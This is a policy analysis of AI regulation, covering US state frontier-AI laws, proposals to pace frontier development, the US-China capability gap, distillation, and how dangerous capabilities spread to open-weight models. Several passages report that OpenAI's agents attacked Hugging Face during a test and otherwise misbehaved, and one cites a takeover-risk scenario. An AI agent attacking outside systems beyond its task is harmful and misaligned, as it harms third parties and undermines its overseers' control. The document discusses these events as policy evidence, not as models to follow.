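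A pause required by law could set a developer back more than these voluntary ones. OpenAI chose what to stop and could restart without anyone's permission, so it could protect its most valuable work. A regulator might stop more work and take longer to let the company resume. But a law would normally stop OpenAI's American rivals too, whereas OpenAI risked losing ground to all of them when it paused alone.

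### Research on regulation and innovation

The best evidence that rules can reduce innovation comes from France. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied labour rules that apply to companies with at least 50 employees. Companies just below that size innovated less, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules. The three economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5 percent. Most of the loss was in small improvements, since a company with a major invention would gain enough from growing to accept the rules.

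American AI laws also have size thresholds, but a developer has much less reason to stay below them. A company with $490 million in revenue would have to turn away customers to avoid an annual audit, and in a market growing this fast, the lost income would far exceed the cost of the audit. The French result is more relevant to rules that become expensive while a company is still small.

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that recover part of the cost of compliance, or even more than the full cost. Tests of this idea have had mixed results. Abiri claims that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", citing a meta-analysis of 58 studies. But he also cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that such rules can encourage cleaner technology and generally have small effects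 on competitiveness.

A carmaker that invents a cleaner engine has innovated, but it hasn't necessarily gained on its foreign rivals. AI rules could likewise produce better safety techniques without making anyone's models more capable. Occasionally, though, rules lead to advances in both safety and capability. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks gives the example of credit cards. After Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud in 1974, payment networks bore more of the losses, and they developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, which was to spot suspicious purchases.

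Opponents of AI rules often point to Europe, which has strict digital laws and few leading technology companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri summarises, thinks those laws explain little of the gap. She accepts that they impose real costs, especially on smaller firms, but gives more weight to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Most of these also result from regulation, so her argument is compatible with the French study and is a defence of digital rules more than of regulation in general.

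Abiri argues that clear rules can even make companies faster. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" where firms can test new products under supervision. Firms in the sandbox got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. IBM reported that adopting common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it needed to approve outside data by 58 percent.

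These figures show that some kinds of regulation are faster than others. The British firms were faster than firms that went through the same regulator's ordinary process, not than firms that went through no process. The investment figure is hard to interpret because firms that complete the tests may have been better firms to begin with. IBM's saving is real if its own figures are right, but clearing data is only one step in building a model.

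Abiri also gives the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as an example of rules that went badly. It raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgage. Abiri concludes that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one. That seems right, but a legislature trying to write a good AI law could still write a bad one.

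### The industry's objections

Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed California's SB 53. A common complaint is that a company must comply with a different law in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that parts of New York's law still differ markedly from California's.

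For frontier developers, though, the three laws overlap so much that complying with one means meeting most of the requirements of the others. They use the same thresholds and almost the same definitions. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, meets the deadlines in all three states. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". If there were an equivalent federal law, Illinois would accept compliance with it in place of its own Act. California and New York allow something similar, but only for incident reports. The complaint will become stronger if more states write their own laws and those laws diverge.

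Another objection is that compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a legal team costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion and 10 percent for one that brings in $50 million. The state laws mostly avoid this problem. Companies below the compute threshold have no duties under them, and a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to report safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports.

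The objection applies much better to laws on the use of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as Alexander describes it, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year. They must also tell the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks frontier safety rules hardly matter to the race, but he worries more about laws like this because small organisations might give up on AI altogether. He expects China to compete mainly by using AI in factories, drones and public services, so slower adoption could hurt America even if its models stayed ahead.

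Opponents also warn that companies and investors will leave for places with fewer rules. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders can consider moving without doing it, and they have many reasons to consider it besides regulation, including access to investors. Moving also wouldn't free a developer from New York's law, which covers any frontier model that operates in the state, unless the developer gave up its customers there.

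The hardest objection to answer is that modest rules grow stricter over time. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed a law without them. New York's regulator can add reporting duties on its own authority. In May 2026 a state senator introduced a bill that would set minimum standards for the safety frameworks that developers can now write for themselves. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee.

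But legislators have also weakened AI bills. After the veto of SB 1047, California passed a replacement without that bill's audits or its ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York legislators also removed an audit requirement from their bill before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rules have moved in both directions, so developers can't rule out much stricter ones after a serious accident.

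### How strict rules would have to be

Rules that only add costs would have to be very expensive to shorten America's lead over China by much. If effective compute grows between fivefold and 13-fold a year, compliance would have to raise a developer's costs by 14 to 24 percent to shorten its lead by one month. That is at least seven times Alexander's estimate of the added cost of present and future rules combined.

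The table compares several kinds of rule with a seven-month lead, assuming China does not slow down. The first row uses Alexander's 2 percent figure, and the second uses the example of a model that raises revenue from $10 billion to $14 billion.

| Rule | Capability lost | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, tests and audits that add 2 percent to costs | 3 to 5 days | 1 to 2% |
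| Three-month wait before release | 10 to 17 days | 5 to 8% |
| Two-week halt to all development | 2 weeks | 7% |
| Three-month halt to all development | 3 months | 43% |
| Six-month halt to all development | 6 months | 86% |

The delay premise therefore looks weak for the laws American states have passed so far and strong for a long halt to development. It is harder to judge for a mandatory wait before release. A three-month wait might hardly slow the developer's research, but the country's businesses and military could not use the model during that time.

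Delays accumulate when regulation repeatedly halts development, but not when it only makes each model wait before release. If every American model had to wait three months before release, each would come out three months late, and the delay would not grow from one model to the next. If developers instead had to stop all work for two weeks after every serious incident, and there were four such incidents a year, they would be about eight weeks behind after one year and sixteen after two.

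## What happens to the follower when the leader slows down

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that American AI rules would not hand China the lead, because Chinese developers depended on American advances. If they were right, regulation that slowed American companies would slow Chinese companies too, so China would gain less than a month for every month that American companies lost.

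Some of the facts have changed since then. A Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, but Chinese models now trail American ones by about half that time. In 2023, followers could build on free American models such as Meta's. Chinese companies now release strong open models of their own and learn from closed American ones through distillation. Toner herself told the Senate in 2026 that distillation probably wasn't the main reason for China's progress. This somewhat weakens the 2023 argument, because Chinese research that doesn't depend on American work would continue during an American slowdown. But Chinese developers are still short of chips, and they still copy American models on a large scale.

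### Proposals for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities. According to IFP, more than 1,300 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to develop ways of pacing automated AI research together with other countries.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the idea in September. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now thinks "an extra year or two" of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

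Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout.

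In a second essay on 30 November, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, with an exception for safety work.

A required 90-day wait would probably slow research only a little at present. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If better AI caused all of that speed-up, evenly over the year, a company using AI that was 90 days out of date would work about 16 percent more slowly. If research speed doubled every three months, the same wait would cut it in half. The wait therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up fastest.

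The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a longer wait of nine months, which by the same reasoning would slow research by about 41 percent today. The wait is one of the group's four options for domestic rules. The simplest is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.

Another option is to divide up each company's compute. For example, a company might have to use 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. It would have to publish the safety research, including most of the code, so a company that passed off other research as safety work would be giving that research to its competitors.

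The group's favourite option is a limit on risk, provided a government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum such as 1 percent a month. In the group's example, which uses illustrative numbers, a race at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The limit reduces this to about 40 percent while keeping America ahead of China. A 40 percent chance is still appalling, and the example shows how little safety the group thinks America could gain by acting alone.

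### Two policies and their effect on China

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of how Chinese developers would respond to an American slowdown. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The estimate builds on IFP's figures of 6.5 months with distillation and 13 without.

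The ChinaTalk article considers two policies. The first limits inputs to AI research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects America to lose part of its lead under this policy, but probably not all of it. The second makes companies wait longer before releasing new models to the public. ChinaTalk thinks this would preserve the true gap, or even widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. It concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI.

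Limits on compute would delay a developer less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the rate that fits IFP's figures, a developer that gives up half its research compute loses about three months of progress, and one that gives up 90 percent loses about 11 months.

The AI Futures Project's rule would severely limit capabilities research. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on making models more capable. The rule would cut this to 5 percent, though the group assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. That would leave the company with a fifth of its old research effort and set it back about seven and a half months. This delay is longer than America's measured lead over China, but shorter than the 13 months by which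 China would trail without copying.

The actual setback could be larger, because companies also use research compute to find better algorithms, so a lasting cut would slow them down every year instead of setting them back once. The group is confident in such aggressive limits only from about when AI can replace all of a company's software engineers. Its members disagree about whether the limits would do any good today.

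### If the leader slows its research

How long America could slow down depends on how much of China's progress would slow with it. Suppose the follower is G months behind and the leader slows to a fraction p of its normal pace. A share c of the follower's progress comes from copying and slows in the same proportion. The rest continues as before. The gap then shrinks by (1 − p)(1 − c) months every month, and the follower draws level after

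G / ((1 − p)(1 − c)) months.

The table uses a gap of 6.5 months between the leader and the follower. In the last column, half of the follower's progress depends on the leader. This is a rough translation of IFP's estimate that copying halves the lag.

| Leader's pace | Months to draw level if the follower keeps its usual pace | Months to draw level if half its progress depends on the leader |
|---|---|---|
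| Stopped | 6.5 | 13 |
| Half of normal | 13 | 26 |
| Three-quarters of normal | 26 | 52 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that slowing gently doesn't let the leader give up more progress in total than stopping does. Working at half pace for 26 months loses 13 months of progress, the same as stopping for 13 months. The most the leader can give up before the follower catches up is G / (1 − c), where G is the leader's initial lead and c is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. With a lead of 6.5 months, that is 6.5 months if the follower doesn't slow at all and 13 months if half its progress depends on the leader.

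By this reasoning, America acting alone could probably not gain the two years at the upper end of Amodei's "extra year or two", and could gain one year only if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It estimates that America leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted. Under the formula, these estimates imply that between a third and two-thirds of Chinese progress would stop if American progress did.

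The 13-month figure could be too optimistic because it rests on the assumption that copied abilities don't help a follower advance on its own. A Chinese company that has distilled a strong American model keeps the abilities it gained when American research stops. It can train its own model further with reinforcement learning, use it to write code for the next one, and keep learning from American models already on sale. If this let the follower keep its usual pace, it would catch up in 6.5 months and could then move ahead.

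In ChinaTalk's view, China has copied most in agentic coding, where a model plans and carries out programming work on its own, and is also closest to the American frontier there. MiniMax's copying campaign, the largest that Anthropic disclosed in February, focused on such work. This gives some reason to worry, because AI research is mostly software work, so these copied skills are the most likely to help Chinese developers keep making progress without a leader to follow.

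### If the leader delays only its releases

A release delay affects copying differently because the leader's research continues. Suppose American companies now release models as soon as they finish them, and a new rule makes them wait six months. Suppose also that Chinese developers match each American model 6.5 months after its release. The table shows the gaps in months of American progress.

| Months since the rule began | China's gap to the best American model on sale | China's gap to the best unreleased American model |
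|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 6, just before releases resume | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 12.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |

For the first six months, Chinese developers are still catching up with models that American companies released before the rule. The true gap doesn't change, but the public one nearly disappears. An American politician who looked only at models on sale would probably conclude that the rule had been a disaster. Later, Chinese developers run out of older models to copy, and the true gap grows towards 12.5 months.

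The true gap would not grow without limit, because a follower that is 13 months behind when it relies on its own work has no reason to fall further back. If American companies waited a year before each release, Chinese models would be 13 months behind the best unreleased American model but only one month behind the best one on sale. A delay that long would therefore leave American businesses with models only slightly better than those of Chinese businesses, even though American laboratories were far ahead.

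The 12.5-month figure again depends on the assumption that a follower cannot build on what it copied. Suppose Chinese developers match the last model released before the rule, then continue at half the American pace using their own research. After 12.5 months, they would be 9.5 months behind the best unreleased American model instead of 12.5. If they continued at the full American pace, the gap would stay at 6.5 months and the delay would have gained America nothing. America would still have kept its lead in this example, which is the main advantage of a release delay over a halt to research.

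But delaying releases does little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because companies could keep using their best models to build better ones. For this reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count delayed release as pacing. Delay also protects unreleased models only from copying by customers. Spies could still steal the weights, and employees could still take ideas to other companies.

### The case against slowing down alone

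In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote in September that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries. He thinks Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than that lead. This is correct if Chinese developers would keep their usual pace. If they would slow down too, American companies could slow down by more than their lead without falling behind.

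In November, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic had just postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If every American company did the same and China didn't slow down, a six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead.

A company that slows down alone risks more. Anthropic's American competitors have plenty of chips and don't need to copy Claude to make progress, so they have little reason to slow down when Anthropic does. They matched OpenAI's o1 in two months and GPT-5 in three, and six weeks is about half to two-thirds of such a lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei's request for a law is therefore consistent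 with Anthropic's commercial interest, though that doesn't make it insincere.

A Chinese breakthrough would also be more dangerous during an American slowdown. If a Chinese developer secretly found a way to make its compute four times as useful, it would gain about 6.5 months, enough to catch up with the American frontier. According to ChinaTalk, this is unlikely because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and because Chinese inventions have spread to American companies in the past. However, a limit on American research would weaken both reasons, because American companies would run fewer experiments and have less compute to exploit anything they learned from China.

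The AI Futures Project replies that America could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. The government would have to notice the danger in time, and companies would have to restart quickly. In Epoch AI's hypothetical, a developer that knew exactly what to do would still need perhaps three months to train a model. A leader that had stopped completely would then have to restart after 3.5 months if the follower kept its usual pace, or after ten months if half the follower's progress depended on the leader. Nobody would know beforehand which case applied, so a cautious government would restart early.

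A slowdown could also cost American companies revenue that they need for chips. In the earlier example of a model that raises annual revenue from $10 billion to $14 billion, a six-month release delay would cut the first year's revenue to $12 billion, 14 percent less than without the delay. If the company also cut its compute by 14 percent, it would lose about three to five weeks of capability. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, but thinks it would not necessarily go to Chinese companies, which have few chips to spare for new customers.

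That is only partly reassuring, because other companies can run open Chinese models on American chips. Customers would be tempted to try them if the public gap fell close to zero, and OpenAI could lose sales even if Moonshot earned nothing. The AI Futures Project's limits on research would hurt revenue less than a release delay, because companies would have to spend most of their compute on serving paying customers.

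Few people propose that America stop alone. Astral Codex Ten notes that even Pause AI, one of the most extreme campaign groups, mainly wants an international pause enforced by treaty. Amodei opposes a pause. According to Common Dreams, he called it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too weak, and he and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

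### Why racing may not preserve the lead

The AI Futures Project doubts that America would keep its lead by going at full speed, as the arguments against slowing down assume, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government. If that government stole the weights, America would lose its lead. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security could leave America with a larger lead when AI became most powerful.

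Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes the same point about security and adds that haste also causes delays. He cites OpenAI's forced pauses and cancelled release after its agents misbehaved, which delayed the company by weeks or months. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about such misbehaviour. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks, but it is hard to know how many, because a slower company could make the same mistakes later.

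Parrack mainly argues that America's advantage lies more in its chips than in its models' lead of a few months. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. If both developers' models were equally good, he thinks the American developer's extra compute would make its research about 1.9 times as fast.

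An American company could therefore lose its lead and still keep up. If it used 29 percent of its compute for research, it would match its Chinese rival's research compute. If it used 57 percent, it would have twice as much as its rival, and on Parrack's estimate its research would go about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the remaining 43 percent for safety, security and customers. China would gain on America during the slowdown, but America could move ahead again afterwards.

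America would also have far more AI at work across the country. If China spent half its compute on research and America spent the same amount, America would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. Parrack thinks this could give America several AI defenders for each AI attacker China used. But having more defenders might not be enough if a slightly better model could find security flaws that all of them missed.

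How each country divides its compute also matters. Parrack considers the objection that China could combine its chips in one national project. If four equal Chinese companies did so, the project would have four times as much compute as each of them has now, against 3.5 times for a leading American company. America would still have most of the world's chips, but no single American company would have as many as the Chinese project. But Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 for companies is much lower than the 16 to 1 that ChinaTalk uses. At 16 to 1, a leading American company would still have four times as much compute as the combined project.

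### Blocking distillation during a slowdown

Most proposals combine an American slowdown with measures to hold China back. Amodei supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. In his November essay, he endorsed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

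Blocking distillation lengthens America's lead, but it also makes Chinese developers less dependent on American progress. If they no longer learn from American models, they won't slow down when American companies do.

In the simple model, these two effects cancel out exactly. With copying, China is 6.5 months behind and half its progress depends on America, so America can give up 13 months of progress before China catches up. If America blocks all copying and waits until the gap has grown to 13 months, China no longer slows down when America does, so America can again give up 13 months. The match is exact because the model assumes that copying accounts for half of both China's progress and its catch-up. Even if the match is not exact, China's dependence on American models should not be counted twice, once as a reason China would slow down and again as a longer lead after America has blocked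 copying.

The effects of release delays and anti-distillation measures overlap for the same reason. In the example, a six-month delay widens the true gap from 6.5 to 12.5 months, and blocking all copying widens it to 13. Doing both still gives a gap of 13 months, rather than 19, because followers who can't copy a model lose nothing when its release is delayed.

America still has good reason to block distillation before slowing down, because nobody knows how well a follower could continue from what it has already copied. If the follower could keep its usual pace, America could give up only 6.5 months with copying, but 13 months if it had blocked copying early enough. Blocking distillation therefore gives America more certainty, and more time if the 2023 argument turns out to be wrong.

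Blocking distillation would take time to widen the gap. Even if China made no progress at all, a gap of 6.5 months would take another 6.5 months to reach 13. If China continued at half the American pace, it would take 13 months. A government that blocked distillation and slowed its own companies on the same day would therefore get little of this benefit.

It would also be hard to stop copying completely. According to ChinaTalk, resellers known as transfer stations offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell the customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough to prevent copying, because researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

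Chip controls don't have the same drawback, because they slow Chinese developers' own work. If tighter controls doubled the compute gap from 16-fold to 32-fold, China's lag without copying would rise from 13 months to about 16. America could then slow down for longer, whether or not China was still distilling American models.

### How large a lead would be enough

Several people in Washington told Qian that stronger export controls and anti-distillation measures would make America comfortable with pacing. She asked them how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the unstated answer is "the larger, the better". If so, no lead would be large enough, and people could always use "get ahead first" to argue against regulating the speed of AI.

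Qian argues that people count Chinese advantages that have little effect on frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, for example, but it can't turn the extra power into AI without advanced chips. Many talented Chinese researchers have returned home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. China also has huge amounts of data, but much of it is of little use for the specialised training that now produces most of the gains. Each new worry gives politicians a reason to want a larger lead, even if the gap between the models has not changed.

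In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities America must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why the models should matter so much more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. These are fair questions. For example, a government that feared AI-assisted attacks on its computer networks would need a lead in computer security, but not necessarily in chatbots.

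It is possible to give Qian a rough number once a government has decided how much progress it is willing to give up. In the model, a slowdown that costs the leader D months of progress shortens its lead by D(1 − c) months. The lead it needs at the start is therefore

D(1 − c) + reserve,

where the reserve is the lead it wants to have left, perhaps three months so that it has time to restart. The smaller figure in each range assumes that half of China's progress depends on America, and the larger one that none does.

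| Progress America gives up | Lead needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | about 4 to 4.5 months |
| 3 months | 4.5 to 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 to 9 months |
| 12 months | 9 to 15 months |

With a lead of 6.5 months, America could give up three months of progress whether or not China slowed down too. It could give up six months only if China also slowed down, and it could not give up a year in either case. A larger reserve would leave less room to slow down, but anyone who wanted one would have to say how large it should be. Any lead America had already used up would be unavailable for a later slowdown, which is an argument for saving some of it until AI is more dangerous.

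Some Chinese commentators see the American proposals as a way to contain China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation has some basis, despite the newspaper's obvious political slant. Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down, and his plan would restrict China's access to chips before seeking its cooperation.

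The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to be safe. If Chinese leaders think the slowdown is meant to keep them behind, they will have less reason to follow it, and may put more money into chips and research that don't depend on America. America could then lose more by slowing down.

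## Whether rules on leading developers reach the copies

Many proposed AI rules would hardly slow leading developers. They would make a developer test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards against misuse, such as refusals to help with hacking. A legislature can require this of OpenAI, but not easily of a Chinese company that reaches the same capability months later and lets anyone in the world download the model.

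### The futility objection

Critics object that such rules are futile because safeguards on the leader's model protect the public only until somebody releases a similar model without them. If a follower is six months behind, that protection lasts six months. After that, criminals can use the follower's model, and the leader's refusals affect only honest customers. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) accept part of this objection in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They write that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more companies develop them, and that it hinders good uses as well as bad ones.

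Open weights make the problem worse. A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can then run copies where nobody can monitor them.

Rules might also push customers towards foreign models that no American regulator can inspect. Many already use them. In the week after its release on 17 October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that offers developers many companies' models, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Customers would have another reason to switch if American models began refusing more legitimate requests. Security staff might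 switch first, because their work requires them to ask about attacks. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Price probably explains more of the switching than safety rules do. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Relaxing American safeguards would do little to win back customers who left for a model that costs about one-seventieth as much to run.

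The objection also assumes that the danger comes from people misusing a copied model, but OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A rule that made OpenAI contain its agents properly would have dealt with that danger, whatever Chinese companies released later.

### How a dangerous capability becomes cheap

For preventing misuse, the value of a rule on leading developers depends on how long they alone have a dangerous ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how such abilities spread. In the model, the performance a developer can reach depends on how much it spends on compute and how efficiently chips and algorithms turn that money into results. As efficiency improves, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get more performance from its existing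 budget (the performance effect).

In one hypothetical example, a model gains "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain threshold. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. The company with the largest budget trains one first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then the largest company has a much better model, so it will usually be the first to encounter the next dangerous capability too.

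Their figures allow a rough estimate of the waiting times. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. That is close to the rate in their example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. With 3.6 as the growth rate g, the earlier formula for converting a compute gap into time gives a wait of about 1.8 years for a company with a tenth of the leader's budget and 5.4 years for a laboratory with a thousandth.

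In practice, followers wait much less time for a capability than the basic model predicts, partly because they copy. Open weights shorten the wait even more. The basic model assumes that every developer trains its own AI, but when DeepSeek publishes an AI's weights, a laboratory with a thousandth of the leader's budget can have them the same day. The leader's safeguards therefore prevent misuse only until the first developer with a similarly capable AI publishes its weights.

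Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They want governments to make the largest developers test for such capabilities and share what they find. A company that doesn't test thoroughly may learn of a danger only after its model is widely available. Compulsory testing gives everyone else more warning, so it is useful even if it prevents no copying.

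The leading companies could also use their better models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do. This becomes harder when models approach the limit of useful performance at a task, because the leader's advantage shrinks. It might not work at all in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of capabilities like this, but they doubt that even worldwide oversight of compute could fully control it.

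### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to people who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks this would fail, and to explain why, she imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that governments should instead use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

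Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that they were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no bottleneck that lasts as long. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

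In computer security, she suggests using the buffer to help operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure improve their defences, and to build the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. In biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. DNA screening is especially useful when models are copied, because it works no matter which model a terrorist used.

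Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, and researchers can get better at forecasting it so that preparation starts earlier. Even a short delay can help a lot. If defenders repaired a fifth of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, 41 percent would still be vulnerable after four months and 21 percent after seven, so an extra three months would roughly halve the number of targets. The Firefox developers' rapid repairs with Mythos Preview suggest that some defenders can move this fast, but a small water company probably can't.

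Toner admits that preparation might fail if several threats arrive at once, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. She thinks chip export controls are a more realistic way to limit how many developers can train frontier models than to keep an existing capability from terrorists.

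### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

AISI's hacking tests show how long one such interval lasted in 2026. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model, became the first model to complete the attack.

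Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, published its joint evaluation with AISI. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

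Kimi K3 was still far behind the leaders. The table compares it with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, and with the leading American models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
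| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Attacks that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The two best closed models completed The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated network, in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. At those rates, an attacker who could retry freely would need two attempts with the better closed model for a 90 percent chance of success, and 22 with Kimi K3. But ten attempts are too few to measure Kimi K3's success rate well, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. An attacker who kept failing on a real network would also risk discovery. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker to find.

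The three-month interval is therefore the time between first successes. By broader measures, open-weight models trailed by longer. AISI warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag didn't predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's big jump. Barry later found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

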